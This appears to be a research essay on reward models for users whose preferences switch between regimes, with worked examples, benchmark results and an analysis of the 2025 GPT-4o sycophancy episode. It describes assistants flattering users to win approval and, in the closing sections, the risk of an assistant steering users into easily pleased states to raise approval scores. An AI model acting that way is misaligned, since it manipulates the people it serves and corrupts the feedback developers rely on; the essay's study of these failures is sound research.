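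The Borda count is a reasonable target in some cases. If every regime ranks the responses in the same order, pooled and average rewards both reproduce that order. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the two rankings also agree if hidden influences add independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. Hurry violates this condition because it makes all short answers more attractive at once. A developer may also want the answer that users would most often prefer to an alternative, or may distrust comparisons of preference strength between regimes. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Shirali and colleagues defend the average. They proved that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data, and they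 see little reason to weight people unequally.

A developer who wants the average needs more than the pooled share for each pair. Shirali and colleagues therefore propose an approximate correction that uses pairs of choices by the same person. We can illustrate the idea by expanding the log-odds around the pooled share p, where C is the variance of the choice probability between regimes:

average gap ≈ log(p/(1 − p)) + ½C(2p − 1)/(p(1 − p))².

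For the hurried or studying user, p = 0.7 and C = 0.08, which gives 0.85 + 0.36 = 1.21, close to the true value of 1.18. For the user with meetings, the same formula moves the estimate from −0.15 to −0.23, further from the true value of +0.61. This kind of correction works when regimes differ moderately but not when one contains a very strong preference. The two choices must also come from the same regime, or they will understate C.

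Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of a hidden criterion using a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on the whole dataset, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. They also trained a model that gives each response a distribution of scores. Ranking responses by the low end of that distribution reduced the rate to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the combined model. These results are good evidence that a hidden criterion matters, but an average of two separately trained rewards would also have to trade one goal against the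 other, so the test does not isolate the effect of the Borda count.

### Annotators and users in different regimes

A reward model can describe annotators perfectly and still be wrong for an assistant's users, if the regimes occur in different proportions among users. Suppose both groups pick the short answer 90% of the time when hurried and 30% otherwise, but annotators are hurried in a quarter of comparisons and users in two thirds. Annotators then pick the short answer in 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 45% of comparisons, so the learned reward gap between the short and detailed answers is −0.20. An assistant trained on this reward writes mostly detailed answers, although users would pick the short one 70% of the time. Collecting more annotations only makes the estimate of −0.20 more precise, and a test on held-out annotators would not detect the problem.

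With a two-regime model, the developer can make a simple correction by keeping both reward functions and re-estimating only the share of each regime from users' answers to an anchor question. This assumes that being in a hurry affects annotators' and users' choices in the same way. But an annotator who rushes to earn more per hour may skim both answers and guess, which is a different regime from wanting a short answer.

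### Leaving out persistence

An analyst could model the regimes but treat each comparison as an independent draw. In *On the Robustness of Mixture Models*, Pouzo, Psaradakis and Sola (2025) show that this can still recover the behavior within each regime, even if outside events affect the switching probabilities. They prove it for a regression with a continuous outcome, but the reasoning carries over to choices because shuffling the comparisons changes neither the regimes' shares nor the choice probabilities within them.

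The result requires the long-run shares to be stable and the explanatory variables, here the features of the prompt and responses, to be unrelated to the regime. The mixture must also be identified without using the order of the data, which is impossible with a single two-option question.

Even when the rewards converge to the right values, the usual standard errors are too small because neighbouring choices are correlated. For the hurried or studying user, the covariances between one choice and all later choices add up to 0.056/(1 − 0.7) = 0.187, and the variance of one choice is 0.21. The variance of the observed share of short choices is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.187/0.21 = 2.78 times what it would be if choices were independent, and its standard error is 1.67 times as large.

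A model without persistence is also bad at identifying which regime a person is in. In a simulated dataset of 1,000 curves from four regimes, Suherlan and colleagues found that two methods that ignored order put 119 and 92 curves in the wrong regime. The corresponding methods that used order misplaced 15 and 5. An assistant that relied on a model without persistence would keep changing the length of its answers in the middle of a spell. But *Hidden Markov Models with mixtures as emission distributions* (2012) reports that, in simulations with independent states, a hidden Markov model gave less accurate state probabilities than a model without persistence.

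### Too few or too many regimes

If there are too few regimes, some of them have to share a reward function, which brings back the pooling problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a user is hurried in 60% of comparisons, studying in 35% and upset in 5%. When studying, the user prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one with probability 0.8, but when upset, with probability only 0.05. If a two-regime model merges studying and upset, the merged regime prefers the blunt answer with probability

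(0.35 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.05)/0.40 = 0.71.

The assistant then writes blunt answers for an upset user, who would almost never choose them. The mistake affects only one comparison in twenty, so it is easy to miss in the average accuracy.

An extra regime is less harmful if it duplicates an existing one. Splitting 100 comparisons from a single regime evenly between two copies raises the standard error of each copy's choice probability by about 40%, but the two estimates still have the right average. The assistant may, however, respond to chance differences between the copies.

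Bayesian methods can leave unnecessary states empty. *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states* (2016) fitted ten states to 100 simulated observations. In 81% of posterior samples, only three states, the correct number, contained any observations. For another dataset of the same size, with five states that were hard to tell apart, 48% of the samples used five states, 39% used six and 11% used seven. The method found all five states with 500 observations.

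A superfluous regime can even improve the estimates for the real ones. Pohle and colleagues simulated data that violated an assumption of a two-state model, such as the shape of the outcome distribution within a state, and the model's estimates for the states were slightly biased. Adding a third state reduced the bias in two of the three scenarios, because the extra state absorbed observations that did not fit. It did not help in the third, where the next state depended on the last two states. With comparisons, a "regime" of random-looking choices might likewise keep misclicks from distorting the main reward functions, although it would be a mistake to treat it as a state of mind.

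### Drift and permanent types fitted as regimes

A model with constant regimes turns gradual changes into steps. Suppose a user's probability of choosing the short answer over the detailed one rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 over 200 comparisons. If an analyst splits the record in the middle, the average probabilities in the two halves are 0.45 and 0.75. At the end of the record, the model's reward gap between the short and detailed answers is then 1.10, half the true 2.20. If the analyst also assumes that people return to earlier regimes, the assistant will predict that the preference for detailed answers will come back, though nothing in the record supports that prediction.

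Fitting permanent types as regimes is harmless if the model can estimate a persistence of 1. It causes problems when some people switch regimes and others don't. Suppose half the population switches like the hurried or studying user, and the other half are permanent types with the same two reward functions in the same shares. The average covariance between choices is 0.068 at a gap of one and 0.0596 at a gap of two, so the formula for a single chain gives a persistence of 0.88 for everyone.

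That figure is wrong for both groups. Ten comparisons after someone was certainly in a hurry, the model gives a 76% chance that they are in a hurry. The true probability is 100% for a permanently hurried person and 68% for someone who switches. The assistant therefore stops relying on lasting preferences too soon and relies on temporary ones for too long. *A modern approach to transition analysis and process mining with Markov models* (2023) describes a remedy in a tutorial on students' ability and test scores. The method gives "stayers" and "movers" separate transition matrices and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group.

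### Discounting old preferences

If preferences have changed permanently, old comparisons reflect preferences people no longer hold. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2024) proposes a version of DPO that gives less weight to older data. A comparison made k steps before the latest one gets weight γᵏ, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, which the paper uses in several experiments, the weights add up to about 20 steps' worth of data, however long the record is.

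They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 2, an open-weight 7-billion-parameter language model, on comparisons spread over 100 time steps. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the comparisons before a change point and another labelled those after it. They evaluated the results on only the latest preferences. The discounted method was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than methods that weighted all data equally, with the largest gains when the change was large and recent. It also gained over 10 points when labels moved gradually from helpfulness to safety, and it matched ordinary DPO when preferences did not change. Adding the time step to the prompt so that ordinary DPO could learn the change made little difference.

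Each of these experiments contains one lasting change, so old data never become useful again. Suppose instead that users are hurried for 70 steps and then study for exams for 30. With equal weights, the share of short choices is 72% and the reward gap is +0.94. With γ = 0.95, the last 30 steps get 79% of the weight, the share falls to 43% and the gap becomes −0.30. An assistant trained at this point will still favour detailed answers after the exams, when most users want short ones again.

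Discounting makes sense if the assistant will be retrained before the regime is likely to change. Take a user who is studying now and has long-run shares of two thirds hurried and one third studying. If λ is the persistence, the user will be studying n comparisons later with probability 1/3 + (2/3)λⁿ. The detailed answer remains the more likely choice only while this exceeds 2/3, which means

λⁿ > ½.

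With a persistence of 0.7, this holds only for the next comparison, and with 0.99, for the next 68. For longer periods, it is better to keep the old comparisons and estimate which regime each came from.

The theory behind the method supports this. Son and colleagues bound the expected loss in reward by a quantity proportional to √B × n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons and B is an upper limit on the total change in preferences over the record. For a single lasting change, B stays fixed and the bound shrinks as data accumulate. If people keep switching back and forth, B grows in proportion to the length of the record, and the bound grows too. The method could still work in particular cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

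### When the assistant affects the regime or the data

An assistant that adapts to its users violates the condition that the responses offered are unrelated to the regime. Pouzo and colleagues warn that estimates are then biased, even with unlimited data. Suppose hurried users rank short answers first, medium second and detailed third, with reward gaps of 1.10 between neighbors, while studying users rank them in reverse, with gaps of 0.42. The assistant shows hurried users only short and medium answers, and studying users only medium and detailed ones. The medium answer loses most comparisons in both groups, so a single reward model ranks it last. Yet both groups rank it second, as would a single reward model trained on randomly assigned pairs if two thirds of the users were hurried.

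The answers may also cause users to switch regimes. Suppose an assistant always writes detailed answers, and its users are hurried two thirds of the time and mostly prefer short ones. The developers retrain it to write short answers, which calm people down. A hurried user now stays hurried with probability 0.6, and a studying user keeps studying with probability 0.9. The hurried share falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and users would pick the short answer in only 42% of comparisons. Retraining on these data brings the detailed answers back, and the cycle starts again.

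Each reward model in this cycle accurately describes the latest comparisons. A developer who assumes that preferences change on their own would see drift, and discounting old data would make the assistant follow that drift faster. The developer needs to compare what happens under each assistant. The short answers match what users want 42% of the time and the detailed ones 30%, so the short ones are better by that measure, even though most users who get them would prefer more detail.

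Modelling how answers affect regimes creates another problem, because an assistant trained to maximise long-run agreement could then benefit from keeping people in a hurry. The best fixed answer pleases a hurried user 90% of the time but a studying user only 70% of the time. Choices alone cannot show whether people are better off in a hurry.

### How far small modelling errors can spread

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how wrong models of human behaviour affect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their actions. They proved that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed behaviour can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider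 unlikely in practice. But they also proved that if the log-likelihood has curvature of at least some positive c everywhere, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most (2/c) times the KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour.

The argument behind this bound also applies to pooled comparisons if we treat the average gap as the true reward. In a Bradley-Terry model with one gap, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability. For the hurried or studying user, an average gap of 1.18 predicts 76.5% short choices instead of the actual 70%, a divergence of 0.011. The lowest curvature between the two gaps is 0.18, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.35, and the actual error is 0.34. For the user with meetings, the divergence is 0.070 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.79. This exceeds the average gap of 0.61, so the bound cannot rule out a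 reversal, which does occur.

A small error in reward parameters can change which answer scores higher. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring errors by the distance between reward functions, because two nearby functions can rank everything in opposite order. For example, reward gaps of +0.02 and −0.02 between two answers give choice probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, but opposite recommendations. Skalse and Abate use a measure based on how rewards rank possible policies, and prove that no continuous model of behaviour guarantees a small error, even if the true behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model.

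This is a worst-case result, and some wrong rankings lose little reward. Choosing the worse of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.02 loses only 0.02, while the reversal for the user with meetings loses 0.61. Skalse and Abate also note that misjudging the overall randomness of choices is harmless, because it rescales the reward without changing its order. This no longer holds when several regimes are pooled. In the three-response example by Shirali and colleagues, doubling the randomness of everyone's choices reverses the pooled ranking of the first two responses when all three appear equally often.

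Simulations confirm that the assumed model of people can matter more than their irrationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares reward inference from several kinds of irrational behaviour. Wrongly assuming that people are noisily rational harmed inference much more than the differences between kinds of behaviour did when each was modelled correctly. Hong and colleagues found smaller effects in their control tasks, where modest errors in the human model led to modest errors in the reward. The findings are compatible because the modelling errors differed in size.

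### The case for a simple model

A developer may not need the true regimes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish between imitating people's behaviour, where an inferred reward only has to help reproduce that behaviour, and finding out what people want, which requires a faithful reward function. An assistant that only predicts which answer a user would pick now is closer to imitation. For the hurried or studying user, tracking the regime barely improves these predictions, so a second reward model may not be worth adding.

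A model that predicts people's choices better can also learn better rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared two models of how people choose between short clips of behaviour. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip. The paper's alternative measures how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions, so it can penalise a car that is about to hit a wall. The alternative predicted people's choices better, and the reward functions learned with it led to behaviour that fitted people's interests better. Neither model includes regimes, but a regime model with the wrong choice rule might have fitted a spurious regime to the choices that the rule failed to explain.

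Making the model more flexible does not guarantee that it will learn the right reward. Skalse and Abate cite a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about learning a reward function and a model of behaviour together from a single stream of data. According to the theorem, a learner that favours the simplest combination always has degenerate solutions available, which fit the data but misrepresent what the person wants.

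A simple model becomes risky when the assistant will face different regime shares or change them itself. A developer can check whether this matters by varying the shares and seeing whether the recommended answer changes. For the hurried or studying user, the short answer has the higher average reward if the user is hurried more than 28% of the time, and it wins most comparisons above 33%. If the developer is confident that the user is hurried at least half the time, an assistant that must give everyone the same kind of answer should write short ones, whether the goal is to maximize average reward or to win most comparisons. The exact share and the persistence of the regimes don't affect that decision.

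## What is known about deployed assistants

Outsiders can't inspect the reward model behind a commercial assistant, so they rely on what developers publish about training and on tests of finished models. The tests show that assistants often miss changes in what a user wants, but they don't show that a misspecified reward model causes this.

### How developers use feedback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the assistant's behaviour. Before a release, a small number of users try the new model, and OpenAI looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers,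 and how they use the product.

Meta has published more detail about a reward model trained to predict whether a user of its Meta AI chatbot would mark a response with a heart emoji (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users do this for only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. The model's input is the response, the user's latest prompt and up to ten turns of the same conversation, so it can use a remark like "I'm in a rush" as context, but not anything from the user's earlier conversations.

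Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions. This is good evidence that the model predicts the overall rate, but a pooled model can do so and still be wrong about each regime. When Han and colleagues trained chatbots to raise this score, heart reactions rose by 9.7% when the score had a low weight in training and by 28% when it had a higher one. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and too much weight on heart reactions could lead the chatbot to sign off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

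Neither company mentions a reward model with regimes or a switching rule, and there seems to be no public report of a deployed assistant that uses one. Developers disclose only part of their training, so some may be using one without having reported it.

An ordinary reward model's scores can depend on a user's state if the prompt describes it. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) used three open reward models to score one reply to each of 127 questions, with and without a description of the user. Describing the user as distressed raised one model's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered another's by 1.12. The paper concludes that the models give conflicting predictions of whether vulnerable users would like the replies. This doesn't follow for a model trained on comparisons, because adding a description changes the prompt, and comparisons don't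 identify the level of reward for a prompt. A better test would score two replies under each description and check whether the reward gap between them changes.

### Models that miss a change

Li and colleagues collected their human ratings for HorizonBench, a test they built to measure whether a model notices that a preference has changed. Each of its 360 simulated users has a six-month history of about 4,300 conversational turns. When a life event changes a preference, the user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference at that point. For example, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. The model must then choose the best of five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies matches the old preference.

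The benchmark has 4,245 questions. To select them, Li and colleagues gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept only those that all five got wrong. Scores can therefore fall below the 20% expected from random guessing, as they did for ten of the 25 models in the main test. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%.

All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly. On average, it made up 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with an expected 25%. Most of the excess comes from conversations written by OpenAI's o3, one of three language models that wrote the benchmark's simulated conversations. The share was 38.2% for o3's conversations, but only 25.7% and 24.6% for those by the other two.

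The drop in accuracy on changed preferences is small but more consistent. Every model did worse on them than on unchanged ones, and the average drop was between 2.5 and 2.9 points in each of the three sets of conversations. But the models also got 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of the difficulty has little to do with change.

Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, were tested on a smaller set of 200 questions. Their scores are not directly comparable with the 52.8%, because Li and colleagues chose questions whose history contains both the old preference and the event that changed it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

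| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Relevant conversations plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5 | 42.0 |

Removing months of irrelevant conversation did not help, so length was not the main obstacle. A single sentence stating the new preference raised accuracy by 22 and 11 points. In a control test on almost the same questions, an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox made no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points. Some of Gemini's gain may therefore not come from the stated preference.

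Retrieval methods, which give the model only a few turns from the history, usually those most similar to the question, made results worse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on changed preferences with the full history and between 40% and 43% with retrieval. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random draw of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A user can talk about a promotion without mentioning how they like their advice, and then the conversation doesn't resemble the question. Mem0, a system that writes memories as conversations arrive, scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1, about the same as the full history.

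People can usually infer a user's new preference when they are given the evidence. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and a majority picked the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. Their task was easier than the models' because they didn't have to find the evidence or choose between complete replies.

HorizonBench shows that models often fail to update when an event implies that a user's preference has changed. It doesn't show that a misspecified reward model caused the failure, because Li and colleagues tested finished models without varying their training. A model might fail to connect a promotion with a taste for direct advice even if its reward model was perfect. To find the cause, a developer could train two copies of one language model, one with a static reward model and one with a reward model that tracks the user's state. If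 the second copy did better only on preferences that had changed, that would suggest the static reward model was causing the failure.

The benchmark also tests lasting changes rather than regimes, since its simulated users have no tendency to return to old preferences. In the human study, only 17.5% of life events met the criterion for changing preferences, so an assistant that assumed a change after every event would usually be wrong about real people.

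Other work tests separately whether an assistant recognises a change and whether it acts on it. For *STALE* (2026), Chao, Bai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, and the assistant must then suggest a commute. The best model they tested scored 55.2%. Their own prototype memory system recognised the user's current situation 91% of the time when asked directly, but adapted its advice only 32% of the time. According to *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), the updated evidence was visible to the model in 67.8% of the failures to adapt. However, many of these scenarios involve changes in circumstances, such as a broken leg that stops someone cycling but doesn't change how much they like it.

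### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

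According to the longer account, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable numbers.

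Preference regimes could explain such an episode. Someone angry at midnight may give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes their side, then wish the next morning that it had urged them to wait. If people rate answers mostly while upset, training on those ratings teaches the assistant to take the user's side. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback is consistent with this explanation, but neither account follows the same person from one state to another.

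There are several simpler explanations. People may like agreement in every state, and giving their ratings more weight would then be enough to produce flattery. The AI newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guesses that flattering answers win a single side-by-side comparison but annoy people when they are everywhere. The people who gave the ratings may also have been different from those who complained. OpenAI could test each explanation with its own data or a small experiment.

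| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| People switch between regimes | The same person rates the same kind of answer lower in another state, and higher again on returning to the first |
| People like agreement in every state | Ratings of flattering answers stay high, even when people judge them a day later |
| People judge answers to their own prompts | They rate flattery lower when it addresses someone else's prompt |
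| People tire of flattery | Ratings fall with the number of flattering answers a person has already received |
| Raters and critics are different people | Each person's ratings are stable, but frequent raters like flattery more |

More than one of these may be true. If people tire of flattery but recover after a break, their tiredness could act as a regime caused by the assistant's answers. But regimes aren't needed to explain anything in OpenAI's accounts, and the Meta experiment produced a similar excess of positive tone by optimising for heart reactions. The simplest explanation is a general liking for agreement combined with a weaker main reward signal.

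The closest evidence of approval followed by regret comes from a study of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave the potentially distorting conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In a group of about 50 conversations, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many then expressed regret, with some writing that "it wasn't me".

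These findings don't show that the people who approved were the same ones who later felt regret, because the study examined each conversation separately. Regret can also come from new information. Someone whose message leads to a breakup may wish they hadn't sent it, even if they would make the same choice again knowing only what they knew then. To detect a regime, researchers would have to ask people to judge the draft again in a calmer state, before they learn how the recipient reacted.

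Three months after the episode, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It also pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits reflect a longer period of use than a thumbs-up does, but they have a similar weakness. If a user opens the assistant whenever they feel lonely, the return rate shows that the assistant appeals to them in that state, but it is little evidence of what they would want in another.

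### Personal reward models with fixed preferences

Researchers have built reward models that adapt to individuals, but these usually assume that each person's preferences stay the same. A recent example comes from Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*. They write the reward for user i as

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(x, y),

where all users share the base functions φ and each user has their own weights w. Training finds starting weights from which a few comparisons are enough to adapt to a new user. The loss is a sum over that user's comparisons, so their order has no effect.

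With a long record, this approach would give a user who is sometimes hurried and sometimes studying the same pooled reward gap as an ordinary model. It could do worse if the record is short. Suppose all the comparisons come from one study session, in which the user picks the detailed answer 70% of the time. The personal model learns to favour detail, but in the long run this user prefers the detailed answer only 30% of the time. A general model that always favoured short answers would be right 70% of the time.

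A careless evaluation could miss this problem. Cai and colleagues divide each user's comparisons into one set for adapting the weights and another for checking them. If a developer split a study session at random, the comparisons in both sets would favour detailed answers and the model would pass. Testing the model on a session from another day could reveal the mistake.

The same structure could accommodate regimes with few changes. Each user would have two sets of weights instead of one, plus a rule for switching between them, and the base functions would stay the same. The developer would need to know who made each comparison and in what order.

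### Infer, ask, offer settings or forget

An assistant can respond to changing preferences in several ways, and each goes wrong differently.

| Approach | Most suitable when | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the regime | Regimes last, and choices or messages reveal them clearly | The user gets an unsuitable answer and may not know why |
| Ask the user | Regimes last, and the user can describe what they want | An interruption, or an answer that the assistant misapplies |
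| Offer a setting | The user knows in advance what they will want | The setting outlives the regime |
| Forget old data | The old preference will not return | The assistant has to learn a returning preference again |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides evidence that people may like an assistant's answers less when it infers too much. Its 87 participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, written with and without access to memories about them. When the assistant had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. When the instructions encouraged the assistant to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers selected queries for which memory changed the answer substantially, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

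Automatic evaluators favoured the answers with memory much more often than the participants did. Existing reward models predicted people's clear preferences with 58.8% accuracy on average, while a model trained on such judgments reached 72.8%. A developer who relied on the existing models could therefore encourage more personalisation than users want. Chao and colleagues also warn that a mistaken update can override a preference that is still valid.

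Asking avoids some of this guesswork, but its value depends on how long the answer stays useful. Suppose the assistant asks the user once whether they are hurried or studying, and learns nothing more. If the user is studying, the assistant should write detailed answers to the current question and the next one, then return to short answers. On average, this produces only 0.19 more answers that match the user's choice than always writing short answers. If persistence were 0.99 and the long-run shares stayed the same, the assistant could rely on the reply for 69 answers, and asking once would produce about 4.1 more matches. Asking is therefore worthwhile for a lasting state such as an exam period, but usually not for a passing mood.

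This calculation assumes that the user replies correctly and the assistant acts on the reply. HorizonBench casts doubt on the second assumption. Even when the history included a sentence stating the new preference, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply 51% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 31%. An assistant that asks should then tell the user how it will change its answers, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding.

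Settings let users choose once instead of being asked each time. ChatGPT has custom instructions, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities and a way to give feedback during a conversation. The main danger is that users forget what they chose. If the hurried or studying user selects detailed answers during a study session and never changes the setting, it will match what they would choose only 30% of the time. A setting that expires at the end of the session would reduce this mismatch, but users would have to choose again.

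Forgetting, like discounting old comparisons, suits lasting changes in preference but not regimes that return. HorizonBench gives some idea of what an assistant loses by relying only on recent messages. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8% when it was given only the ten most recent turns.

Newer memory systems keep a history of changes instead. *Reglos* (2026) adds entries to a user's memory without overwriting earlier ones, and records changes in preferences and requests to forget something. *TransMem* (2026) stores each change as a separate record and retrieves it when a question depends on it. A dated history could also help estimate a switching rule, because it preserves the order of changes and shows when an old preference returns. But the entries are a language model's interpretation of what the user meant, so errors in them could look like switches.

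Inferring a user's preference regime becomes riskier when developers reward the assistant for approval, because the assistant could then earn more reward by moving users into a regime in which they are easy to please. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a related process in which an assistant drifts towards whatever keeps a user talking, but gives no measurements. None of the evidence from OpenAI, Meta or Claude's users shows a deployed assistant learning to steer people between preference regimes.

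Approval figures could hide such steering. Suppose two assistants both satisfy hurried users 90% of the time and studying users 70% of the time. With the first, users are hurried in two thirds of conversations, so overall approval is 83%. The second writes in a way that keeps people rushed, so they are hurried in 80% of conversations and overall approval is 86%. A developer who looked only at approval would release the second assistant, although it serves neither group better. Comparing the assistants on the same mix of hurried and studying users would remove the second's advantage, but the developer would first have to identify these regimes.
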